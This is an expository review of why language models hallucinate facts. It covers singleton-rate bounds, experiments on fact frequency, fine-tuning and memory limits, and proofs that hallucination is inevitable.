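Training data mention every country's capital many times, so the singleton rate for capitals is zero, and so is the lower bound. Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely hallucinate capitals. The lower bound cannot explain this, because a bound of zero is consistent with any error rate. The memorise-and-guess algorithm comes closer to explaining it, because it shows that a calibrated model can answer such questions almost without error.

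Celebrities' birthdays appear many times, while those of most other people appear once or never, so a single rate for all birthdays hides a large difference. In the toy world, the singleton rate among the half million statements about obscure people is 0.905. For questions about these people alone, the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.74 on the error rate, and the spreading model's actual error rate is 0.90. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version of their bound that covers several types of fact at once, each with its own monofact estimate. This version has a larger sparsity term, which grows in proportion to the number of types.

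Obituaries are close to the opposite extreme from capitals. A private person's date of death may be reported only once, in a local newspaper. If every obituary is about a different person and no other text repeats the date, the singleton rate for dates of death is 1. Adding more obituaries to the training data would not lower the rate, because each would be about a new person. Kalai and colleagues mention town meeting notes as another source of facts that appear once.

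For obituaries it also matters which questions people ask. The theorem assumes that questions come from the same distribution as the training examples, so nearly all of them would be about people whose notices the model has not read. If a family asks about a relative whose notice is in the training data, the theorem gives no reason for the model to get the date wrong.

Books and articles should have a low singleton rate because authors and publishers list them in many places, except for work so recent that nobody else has listed it yet. Invented citations therefore need a different explanation.

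The 20% figure for birthdays is a hypothetical example, and so is Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that half of all posts about people's lunches might state a fact that appears nowhere else. Neither paper measures the singleton rate in an actual pretraining corpus. Measuring it would be difficult, because real text departs from the theorem's assumptions in ways that can change the count considerably.

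### Counting singletons in real text

Kalai and Vempala assume that each document states at most one fact. They say this is only for simplicity and that a version with several facts per document would need more notation. But they concede that several facts per document might make models less likely to hallucinate, in which case their bound would not apply.

Documents with many facts also make the estimate less precise. Suppose a million birthdays come from a thousand parish registers, each listing a thousand people who appear nowhere else. If one person in a register is missing from the data, the other 999 are missing too. The sample behaves more like a thousand draws than a million, and with a thousand draws the theorem's correction term is larger than 1.

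Some facts also imply others. Kalai and Vempala point out that a sentence about someone's lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday implies that this person has eaten at Salumeria, so a model could state the second fact correctly without having read it. Similarly, a person whose birthday is missing from the data may have a twin whose birthday is included. When many missing facts follow from others in this way, the missing mass overstates the errors that a model has to make.

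Copied text has a much larger effect on the count. Suppose a second website copies all of the toy world's million statements. The training data now contain two million statements and no singletons, so the singleton rate is zero and the lower bound is negative. Yet the missing mass is still 0.452, because the copies add no new birthdays. The argument about wheels that spin after training still holds, since it requires only that the data do not determine the answer. The Good-Turing step fails because it treats every statement as an independent draw.

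Developers try to remove duplicates, which Kalai and Vempala cite as a reason to expect singletons even in a corpus that covers most of the web. But removing too many repeated statements makes the singleton rate too high. If developers kept only one statement about each person, the toy world's data would shrink to about 475,800 statements, all singletons. The singleton rate would then be 1, while 45% of ordinary questions would still be about missing people. In practice, deduplication mostly removes copied documents, so a fact that two authors report in different articles still appears twice. The singleton rate is a good guide to errors only if the data repeat each fact about as often as independent draws from people's writing would.

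The theorem also assumes that the world doesn't change. Text collected up to a certain date contains nothing about people born later or later events, and the number of singletons in it can't be used to predict how many questions users will ask about them. The singleton rate is therefore likely to underestimate how often a model gets such questions wrong.

Both theorems count facts, but a corpus consists of sentences, which can state the same fact in different words. A program that compared only the wording would count a fact stated in two different ways as two singletons. If every sentence in the toy world had its own wording, such a program would find a singleton rate of 1, because it would count even each statement of Einstein's birthday as a singleton. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each fact has only one wording, which is reasonable for dates in a fixed format.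 They expect that models would hallucinate even more if facts had several wordings, but they do not prove it.

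## What experiments show about fact frequency and hallucination

Counting how often a fact appears in real text is difficult, but a rough count is possible. In 2022, a year before Kalai and Vempala first circulated their theorem, two groups used rough measures of frequency to compare how well language models answer questions about common and rare facts. Later researchers wrote or selected the training data themselves, so they knew how often each fact occurred. Two teams have used this method to vary the singleton rate directly.

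### Counts in real training text

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran software over 2.1 terabytes of text to find every mention of a known person, place or thing. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they then counted the documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?"

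BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when it contained about ten thousand. Smaller models and a second set of questions showed the same trend. The questions with few relevant documents did not seem to be harder in themselves. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, and so did language models that received the right paragraph along with the question.

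To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. The second time, they left out every document relevant to a sample of the questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure of frequency that is easier to obtain, monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. They built PopQA, 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, scored 15% on the same 4,000, so size made little difference for these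 questions. Some correct answers were probably guesses, since models often gave the most common answer to a type of question, such as "red" for a colour.

The two groups disagreed about larger models. Mallen and colleagues expected them to help mostly with popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts also improved with size, but so slowly that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions about them. That figure comes from extending a straight line far beyond the largest model tested, so it is weak evidence about later models with different training. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) write in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that larger models still do worse on rare facts than on common ones, but the studies they cite as evidence are from 2024 or earlier.

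Neither of the 2022 studies tests the lower bound on hallucination. The bound concerns facts missing from the training data, and Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with no relevant document. The memorise-and-guess algorithm would have answered nearly all the remaining questions correctly. Some of the documents the researchers counted as relevant don't state the answer. When they read one document for each of 300 questions, only a third contained enough information to answer. But if a third of all relevant documents state the answer, independently of one another, the chance that none of ten does is only about 2%. BLOOM was wrong on 75% of questions with ten relevant documents, so most of these errors concern facts that the training data probably contained but the model failed to learn or recall.

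Both studies also measured accuracy, which counts "I don't know" as wrong. This probably made little difference for base models prompted with several answered questions, because such prompts discourage abstaining. But accuracy doesn't measure hallucination in models that abstain often.

### How often a model must see a fact

The memorise-and-guess algorithm needs to see a fact only once, but neural networks usually need many repetitions. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies and controlled how many times each fact appeared. They measured the models' knowledge in bits. A birthday chosen from 365 equally likely days, for example, contains about 8.5 bits. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times.

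The exposures do not have to repeat the same sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li usually varied the wording and the order of the details, and they note that a single pass through Wikipedia might present the capital of the United States 1,000 times.

Useless text makes rare facts especially hard to learn. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless text. This reduced the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 when each useful fact had 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 when each had 1,000. With 100 exposures, putting a special marker at the start of every useful text cut the loss from 20-fold to twofold. The models learned to prioritize the marked texts without being given the marker's meaning.

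A fact seen 100 times is rare by these standards but still far more common than a singleton. A real network will therefore probably get some singletons wrong, along with the facts it has never seen, and so make more errors than the memorise-and-guess algorithm.

### When hallucinations appear during training

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) also trained models on invented biographies and tracked what the models learned over time. They tested each model's knowledge of a person using wordings it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting a sentence from training.

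The models learned in three stages. First, they learned how common each birthplace, employer and so on was in the whole population. They then made no visible progress for a long time. During this plateau, a model gave the same spread of possible answers for every person, much as the spreading model does for people missing from its data. It began to link particular people to particular facts only after the plateau.

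The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. Zucchet and colleagues traced the plateau to the network's attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next prediction. During the plateau, the network was learning to use a person's name when predicting a fact about them. When the researchers trained a new model with attention patterns copied from a model that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. Making some people appear more often than others in the data shortened the plateau, but it slowed later learning about the less common people.

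Zucchet and colleagues report that hallucinations appeared as soon as the models began to learn about individuals. They use "hallucination" to mean overconfidence. The models started to favour particular wrong answers about people who were not in the training data, though with less confidence than they showed for people who were. Under Kalai and Vempala's definition, the models were already hallucinating during the plateau, when they spread their guesses. After the plateau, their confidence became a worse guide to their errors.

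This overconfidence is consistent with the premise that pretraining keeps miscalibration small. The training biographies covered a fixed population and the test used people outside it, so overconfidence about those people did not raise the training loss. It would raise the loss in ordinary text, where unfamiliar people keep appearing.

### Varying the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, describe their study as the first to investigate experimentally how hallucination depends on miscalibration and the singleton rate, which they call the monofact rate. (The paper lists two reviewers, whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala.) To control the singleton rate, they copied each true fact a random number of times and drew the training examples from the resulting pool. They chose the number of copies from a Pareto distribution,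 so most facts had few copies and a few had very many. By changing one parameter of this distribution, they could vary the data from highly repetitive to almost all singletons.

The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The facts were film records, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Each model learned from 10,000 records and then generated 10,000. A bigram model can start one record and switch to another with the same director, which may produce a film that doesn't exist. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%, and miscalibration also rose.

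A hallucination rate of half the singleton rate is compatible with the 2024 theorem because the theorem subtracts miscalibration. With 10,000 examples, it also subtracts 0.07 for sampling error. If the theorem's assumptions held and false records vastly outnumbered true ones, a model with a singleton rate of 100% and a hallucination rate of 50% must have had a miscalibration of at least 0.43. The later theorem's correction for 10,000 examples is much larger, at 0.90, so that theorem guarantees nothing unless the singleton rate is above 90%.

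Miao and Kearns considered treating the bound as an equation and estimating how much each term contributes. They found that the coefficients varied greatly with model class, model capacity and the data, so they reported only the direction of each relationship. A singleton rate of 20% therefore can't be converted into a predicted hallucination rate, even for a model whose miscalibration is known. The study shows that hallucination changes in the direction the theorem suggests, but it did not strictly check the inequality.

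Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots: two sizes of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2. The training sets contained 10,000 invented biographies with seven details each and had singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. They measured the hallucination rate, which was the share of statements that were false when a model wrote freely, and inaccuracy, which was how often the model's most likely completion was wrong when a prompt asked for a detail about a named person. With fewer singletons, the models learned faster, hallucinated less and answered prompts more accurately.

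This result has more than one possible cause. All the training sets were the same size, so those with fewer singletons also contained fewer different people. At a singleton rate of 15.5%, there can be at most about 5,800 different biographies among the 10,000, compared with nearly 10,000 at the highest rate. The models trained on sets with fewer singletons therefore had less to learn, and much of it was repeated more often. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a smaller missing mass and how much from better memorization of repeated facts.

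### Repeating selected examples

Miao and Kearns also kept the singleton rate fixed and changed miscalibration by giving some training examples extra weight. For the bigram models, they added one count for each pair of neighbouring items in the chosen records. Doing this for 312 of 5,000 records halved hallucination in some cases, especially when the singleton rate was high. When they added the extra count for every record, hallucination returned to its original level, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

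At a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times during the last third of training increased the smaller T5 model's miscalibration and reduced its hallucination rate by roughly 40%. Accuracy on prompts stayed about the same, but it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

The toy world shows why repetition can help. After a million statements, the spreading model gives 45% of its probability to people missing from its data, and its error rate is also about 45%. If it moves 10 percentage points of this probability to Einstein's birthday, its error rate falls to 35% and δ rises from 0 to 0.1. The model has learned no new facts, but it writes about Einstein more often. Miao and Kearns warn that repeating facts may have this side effect of making a model bring them up more often.

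The improvement also depends on the subject being left open. If a user asks for Mara Quill's birthday, a tendency to write about Einstein does not help, and the model still has to abstain or guess. This fits the experiment, in which hallucination in free writing fell sharply while accuracy on prompts hardly changed. The 40% reduction is therefore weak evidence that repetition would make a chatbot's answers more reliable.

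The results also differed between architectures. Repeating examples late in training reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models. Repeating them early made little difference in T5 but reduced hallucination by 8–10% in GPT-2. Doing both had no clear effect on any of the models. Miao and Kearns advise developers to choose the timing according to the architecture. Most current chatbots have the same basic design as GPT-2, for which the benefit was much smaller than the headline figure.

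### Unseen truths

The theorems treat nearly everything new that a model writes about arbitrary facts as false. In science, some new statements are more promising than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues adapted the 2024 theorem to cover such statements, which they call the frontier. Given the training data, each statement on the frontier has a chance of being true that lies between two values, α and β. Whichever of them a model favours, the expected share of true ones also lies between α and β. The expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods on the frontier is therefore between

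α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β)

If every candidate has a 60% chance of being true, a model can expect three discoveries for every two falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove that the expected probability a model gives to discoveries is at most β times the sum of the singleton rate, the miscalibration and a sampling term. The bound requires calibration not to mix frontier statements with statements from the training data. The singleton rate thus indicates the potential for discoveries as well as for errors.

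Experiments in materials science and genomics tested the idea on two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. In the first task, a model received a list of chemical elements, some desired properties and a crystal structure with the elements' identities removed, and had to name the exact compound. The training compounds came from the November 2024 version of a public database, and the test compounds first appeared in the September 2025 version. In the second task, the model had to find a single edit to a DNA sequence that would change the sequence's activity in three cell types by specified amounts.

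More singletons led to more discoveries in both tasks and with both models. With 16 attempts per compound, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the test compounds after training on data with no singletons and 27.8% after training on singletons alone. Longer reasoning raised the success rate but did not remove the trend. Repeating the same training data three or five times removed the trend and made the model's confidence less accurate, especially at high singleton rates.

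A simpler explanation is that data with more singletons cover more combinations of elements. To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 compounds that always covered 5,000 combinations. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate, which rules out the number of combinations as the explanation. But raising the singleton rate in this design also makes the data less even, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects. At a singleton rate of zero, each combination has two compounds, while at 40% there are 4,000 combinations with one compound and 1,000 with six.

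When gpt-oss-20b had to name held-out compounds from the same version of the database as its training data, hallucinations and discoveries increased together, as expected if both come from the missing mass. But on the later compounds, 98–99% of the model's output was new at every singleton rate, and more singletons meant more discoveries and fewer hallucinations. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in the kinds of compounds, since 72% of the test compounds contained combinations of elements that never appeared in training. The theorem applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data.

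These experiments differ from the birthday theorem more than the shared mathematics suggests. For compounds, a singleton is a combination of elements that occurs once, so water and hydrogen peroxide count as a repetition although they are different compounds. In the DNA task, a singleton is a sequence unlike any other in the training set. A compound that met all the requirements but differed from the one in the database would count as a hallucination. The study is good evidence that the composition of training data affects how many true new answers a model gives when the answers are partly predictable, but it provides little evidence about facts as arbitrary as a stranger's birthday.

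### Teaching new facts to a trained model

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning a model on new facts affects its recall of facts it has already learned. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and questions built from Wikidata, a public database. They asked each question with ten different prompts, sampling repeatedly, and classed the fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. About 36% of the facts were unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

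The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions was highest, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of them and they did little harm. With 50 passes it learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions fell. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a linear formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

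Accuracy is in per cent, and k and u are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the fine-tuning set. The formula explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. The effect also carried over to other types of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

Fine-tuning on unknown facts hurt the model's recall of even well-known facts. The original model had answered some test questions correctly with every prompt when it gave its most likely answer. A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts still got 95.6% of these right if training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

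Gekhman and colleagues use accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination, but in one of their experiments the model that got more questions right also gave more than twice as many wrong answers. In a fine-tuning set that was half known and half unknown facts, they replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. Measured over all the questions, abstaining reduced correct answers from 43% to 36% and wrong answers from 57% to 22%.

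It is less clear why learning new facts causes errors about old ones. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers that its existing knowledge does not support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier evidence that newly learned answers also become more likely in unrelated contexts. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" does not show which explanation is right, because it removes both the practice in guessing and the new facts.

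The experiments with invented biographies support a third explanation, that new facts overwrite old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped accuracy recover but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns stayed almost the same, so the models could probably still look facts up by name. The researchers reproduced the collapse in a simple network with no attention, which suggests that the damage occurs in the layers where the facts are stored.

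## Why models also get frequent and learnable facts wrong

Invented citations are among the best-known hallucinations, but the bound for rare facts does not explain them. Because most books and articles appear in several places, few citations are singletons (facts that the training data state exactly once), and the lower bound on citation errors should be close to zero. Kalai and colleagues raise this puzzle themselves.

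Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors could come from the model itself. A program could copy every title from the training data into a database and look each one up without a mistake. A neural network has to encode the titles in the same parameters as everything else it learns, which is less reliable. Statisticians call the resulting error approximation error or misspecification. It can occur when no setting of the model's parameters captures the concept, or when a good setting exists but training did not find it.

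### Models that cannot represent the rule

Suppose we fix a model's architecture and let its parameters θ vary. Each setting gives a language model p̂_θ, and each threshold t between 0 and 1 turns that model into a classifier, which accepts response r to prompt c if p̂_θ(r | c) is greater than t. Let G be the family of all these classifiers. The lowest error rate that any of them can reach is

opt(G) = min over g in G of Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)]

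where x comes from the Is-It-Valid mix and f(x) is its correct label. This number depends on the architecture and the task, so no amount of training lowers it. It is never above 1/2, because a threshold of 1 rejects everything, which is correct for half of the mix.

Since every classifier in the family fails at least this often, opt(G) can replace the misclassification rate in the variant of the reduction theorem for questions with exactly one acceptable response and at least C options. The result is the multiple-choice theorem:

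err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt(G)

Without a calibration term, the inequality holds for any model with that architecture, however developers trained it.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a trigram model and two equally common prompts. "She lost it and was completely out of" should be followed by "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" by "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the two words before it, here "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability after both prompts. A classifier built from these probabilities must accept "her mind" after both or reject it after both, and either way it is right about one prompt and wrong about the other. The same applies to "his mind". So opt(G) is 1/2 and, with C equal to 2, the bound on the error rate is 1/2, as Kalai and colleagues prove in a supplement.

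A direct calculation gives the same answer. If the model writes "her mind" with probability q and "his mind" otherwise, it is wrong with probability 1 − q after "She" and q after "He". Its average error rate is 1/2 for every q.

More data would not help, even if the training text contained both sentences a million times. A longer window would help, but it would have to cover eight words to include "She". With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10³² possible sequences of eight words, and no corpus contains more than a tiny fraction of them. A model with such a window could represent the rule but would lack the data to learn it. Transformers largely avoid this problem because attention lets them use "She" without learning each eight-word sequence separately.

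### Letters hidden inside tokens

Modern models have their own representational difficulty. The 2025 OpenAI preprint describes a test in which several chatbots were asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

The letters of a word are hardly an arbitrary fact, since anyone who can see them can count them. But a language model receives text as tokens and processes each token as a single unit, without access to the letters inside it. For example, it receives "DEEPSEEK" as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K.

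Tokens preserve spelling, whereas the trigram model's window discards the word needed for the prediction. Each token always stands for the same letters, so a network can learn what they are. For letter counting, opt(G) may therefore be low for a large transformer, with the errors coming from a poor fit. Evidence from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, supports this reading. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, counted letters reliably by spelling the word out, noting whether each letter was a D, and giving the total.

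Spelling out the word puts its hidden letters into text that the model can use in later steps. These written steps change the probabilities of the final answers, so in the classification argument, R1 corresponds to a better classifier for this task than V3. The preprint draws the same conclusion, assuming the two models had similar training data. It also acknowledges that questions about letters may be unusual in training text, but treats this as the smaller factor because a reasoning model can answer them.

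### Too little memory for the facts

Writing out steps helps much less with arbitrary facts. If a model has not stored the number of an article's first page, it cannot work it out by reasoning. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, released in February 2026, analyses a model that has seen every fact but has limited memory for them.

The analysis starts with a large collection of plausible statements, of which n, chosen at random, are true. The model learns the list of true statements during training but retains only a limited number of bits about it. It must then rate, from 0 to 1, its confidence that any given statement is on the list. Every statement not on the list counts as false, so the missing mass causes no errors, and a model with enough memory would never err. Computer scientists call this task membership testing and have studied it since the 1970s for Bloom filters,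 compact data structures that check whether an item belongs to a stored set.

Let μ_K be the distribution of the model's confidence over true statements, and μ_N its distribution over false ones. The theorem says that, as true statements become a vanishing share of all the candidates, the memory needed per fact approaches the smallest possible value of

KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) = Σₓ μ_K(x) log₂(μ_K(x)/μ_N(x))

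where x runs over the confidence levels and the two distributions must meet whatever limits we set on errors. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the model treats true and false statements alike. It grows as the model separates them.

In the simplest case, the model answers only yes or no, accepting every fact and a share ε of the falsehoods. The theorem then gives a result known since 1978, that the model needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. A counting argument shows why. A set that contains a share ε of all candidates will contain n randomly chosen facts with a probability of about εⁿ. The model therefore needs about 1/εⁿ possible memory states for one of them to fit the facts, which require n · log₂(1/ε) bits. If the model has one more bit per fact, it can halve the share of falsehoods it accepts.

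For birthdays, a false-positive rate of 1% requires 6.6 bits per person. The model still accepts about 3.6 of the 364 wrong dates for each person. If it picked its answer uniformly at random from the dates it accepts, it would be wrong about 78% of the time. A low false-positive rate can therefore lead to frequent wrong answers, because there are many more possible wrong answers than right ones.

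By the same formula, the model needs about 11.8 bits to accept only 0.1 wrong dates per person. That is too high, because storing the exact date takes only 8.5 bits. The formula assumes that facts are a vanishing share of the candidates, and one in 365 is too large a share at this level of accuracy. A model that uses the fact that everyone has exactly one birthday would need about 6.3 bits for the looser standard and 8.4 for the stricter one. The formula is much more accurate for facts with millions of possible answers.

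### Why the errors are confident

The theorem implies that, when training uses a logarithmic loss such as cross-entropy, the most memory-efficient model gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most falsehoods zero confidence and the rest the same confidence as the facts. A shortage of memory therefore doesn't lead it to give half-remembered statements middling confidence. If the model has b bits per fact, the share of falsehoods that receive the same confidence as facts is 2⁻ᵇ. With three bits per fact, this is one falsehood in eight.

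No confidence threshold can remove these falsehoods without also rejecting every fact, because the model scores them the same way it scores facts. Giving them middling scores would take memory to distinguish them from facts, and the model can use that memory better by rejecting other falsehoods outright.

A model needs less memory if it is allowed to forget some facts. By the same theorem, a yes/no rule that may reject half of the facts needs 2.3 bits per fact, instead of 6.6, to keep false acceptances at 1%. But as the number of candidates grows, the memory needed per fact to accept no falsehoods rises without limit, unless the model rejects every fact.

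Experiments on small transformers with between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters tested the theory. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and training rewarded the models for high confidence in these strings and low confidence in other random strings. When the models' confidence in the facts was concentrated near one value, many false strings received similar confidence, as the theory predicts. The models stored about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the losses they reached. Giving more weight to recognising facts led the models to recognise more of them but also to accept many more falsehoods.

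Another experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with two billion parameters. The researchers froze its weights and trained a small add-on to recognise 10,000 numbers. In each run, these were either random 13-digit numbers or real book identifiers (ISBNs). The false ISBNs had realistic prefixes and valid check digits. Pretraining made the model learn faster but did not improve the trade-off between memory and errors. In one run on ISBNs, the add-on stored about 3.4 bits per number. Since these runs used about 18% more information than the minimum, the theory implies that roughly one false ISBN in eight received as much confidence as a real one.

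The models in both experiments learned from labelled falsehoods and only had to judge statements, whereas a base model generates text and is trained without such labels. The reduction theorem connects the two settings because a base model's probabilities also give a yes/no rule for judging statements, and the memory limit applies to every such rule. With two bits per fact, the rates of false rejection and false acceptance add up to at least 24%. If all facts are equally common, this sum is twice the misclassification rate, so a calibrated model's error rate is at least about 24% when false candidates vastly outnumber true ones. The classification argument therefore covers errors caused by limited storage, even on facts that the model has seen.

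### How much a model can store

The small transformers stored close to 2 bits per parameter, about what Allen-Zhu and Li found for facts seen 1,000 times. The add-on for Qwen3.5-2B stored only about 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, probably because its adjustments to the frozen network were limited.

At 2 bits per parameter, about 21 million parameters could hold all 5,000,010 birthdays in the toy world. Large language models have many billions of parameters, so total capacity alone cannot explain why they get such facts wrong. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* relies on the claim that only a small part of a model's capacity is available for arbitrary facts. Training methods that help a model generalise tend to limit memorisation. Training also tends to use parameters for grammar and other regular patterns rather than arbitrary facts, because learning those patterns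 improves the prediction of far more text.

The paper supports this claim with an experiment by another group, which trained models on 400,000 invented profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters answered correctly about 40% of the time for people who appeared four times in the data. A model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of these people wrong, though its sentences were fluent. But at 2 bits per parameter, the larger model had room for more than 1,200 bits per profile, far more than a short profile should need. Too few repetitions would explain its errors on these people at least as well as too little space. The theorem counts the information a model has stored, so it does not distinguish a model that ran out of room from one that never learned the fact.

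Both explanations could apply to citations. If an article could have appeared in any of 30 years and started on any of 2,000 pages, the year and first page alone take about 16 bits to specify, nearly twice as many as a birthday, and one wrong detail makes the citation false. An article mentioned on ten web pages is not a singleton, but BLOOM usually failed to answer a trivia question when its training data contained only ten relevant documents. A failure to learn or store the details is therefore a plausible cause of invented citations. This remains a conjecture, because Kalai and colleagues do not measure how the error rate for citations depends on the number of mentions.

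### Interference from common associations

A model can also get a rare fact wrong because the fact resembles a common one. Suppose that "He" begins 90% of the prompts in the trigram example and "She" only 10%. A trigram model that fits these data writes "his mind" 90% of the time after both prompts. It is wrong on 18% of all prompts, but on 90% of those that begin with "She". Here opt(G) is 0.1, so the theorem guarantees only that the overall error rate is at least 10%. A model that always writes "his mind" achieves that minimum but is wrong on every prompt that begins with "She".

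The same thing can happen in a large network that does not fully separate two similar names, one of them famous. The famous person's details then become the most likely answer for the other person too. The classification argument covers this case, since the model's probabilities fail to distinguish a valid answer from an error. But these errors barely change the average error rate, because the affected prompts are rare. The OpenAI preprint mentions "spurious correlations" only in a list of causes from an earlier survey, and does not estimate how many hallucinations they cause.

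### Prompts unlike the training data

Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a model receives in use differ from its training data. The preprint's example is the question "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which it suggests may be unlikely in training data. But the riddle is old, so a better example might be a version with two pounds of feathers and one pound of lead. A model that follows the familiar pattern would wrongly answer that they weigh the same.

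Distribution shift is best treated as a separate cause of errors, because the classification argument only partly covers it. The reduction theorem holds for any set of prompts if the miscalibration, δ, is measured on those prompts. But pretraining keeps δ small only on prompts like those in the training text. On unfamiliar prompts δ can be large, and the theorem then guarantees no minimum error rate, although the shift can still cause errors.

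Requests for articles that don't exist may also contribute to invented citations. A user who asks for an article supporting a very specific claim may be asking for one that nobody has written. In that case, the only valid response is to say that no such article is known, however often real articles appear in the training data.

### Falsehoods in the training data

Real corpora contain many errors, and the preprint cites several studies in which models repeated them. Suppose 30% of the statements about one of the ten famous people in the toy world give the same wrong date. A model that matched the training distribution exactly would give that date 30% of the time. More data about an obscure person usually makes errors less likely, but more data with this mistake in the same proportion would bring a model closer to the 30% rate.

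The theorems exclude false training data, so it is a separate cause of errors, in addition to those the classification argument covers. The counterpart in classification is a classifier that learns from wrong labels. The preprint presents this similarity as self-evident and does not treat it formally.

### Questions that take too much computation

Some questions have answers that take too long to work out. The earlier example of decrypting a message without the key is a direct case of the classification argument. Neither a larger model nor more training text would lower the error rate.

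Step-by-step reasoning solves letter counting because the task needs only a few steps per letter, but it cannot break a secure code. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer testing a trillion every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. A model can still avoid a false answer, because a request to decrypt a message without the key is easy to recognise and "I don't know" is a valid response. But pretraining alone would not teach a model to respond this way if the training data always gave the decrypted message.

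## Whether hallucination is inevitable, and what later training changes

A model asked to decrypt a message that nobody can decrypt does not have to state a falsehood, because it can decline to answer. Yet articles and research papers often call hallucination inevitable, and some cite proofs. The proofs are sound, but they cover different models and do not all define hallucination the same way.

### A wrong answer for every program

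Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the broadest claim, which covers every computer program that takes text as input and always returns text. They assume that each input has exactly one correct output, and they count a model as hallucinating if it gets at least one input wrong at every stage of its training.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The models are listed and numbered from 0, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and the possible inputs are numbered s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The correct answer to each input is then defined to differ from the answer given by the model with the same number. If model 0 answers s₀ with "9 May", for instance, the correct answer could be "10 May". Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one input. If the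 correct answer to each sᵢ differs from the answers of all the models from 0 to i, every model is wrong about infinitely many inputs. Model 5, for example, is wrong about s₅ and every input after it.

The list can include every program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. According to Xu and colleagues, this covers all existing language models. Every program on the list then fails on the same set of correct answers. For programs in general, they prove that each one fails on some set of correct answers, which may differ from program to program.

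The proof fixes the models first and then chooses facts that contradict them. Real facts, such as Mara Quill's birthday, aren't chosen to contradict a chatbot's answers. The theorem shows that no model is right in every possible world, but it doesn't give an error rate for the actual one.

Xu and colleagues try to close this gap by naming real tasks that are too hard for existing models. One is to write out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ such strings, so no model could finish. But a model could reply that the list is too long to write, and most people would not call that a hallucination. The formal definition does, because it counts any output other than f(s) as an error. In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they limit their conclusion to models that eventually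 answer some question from outside their training data.

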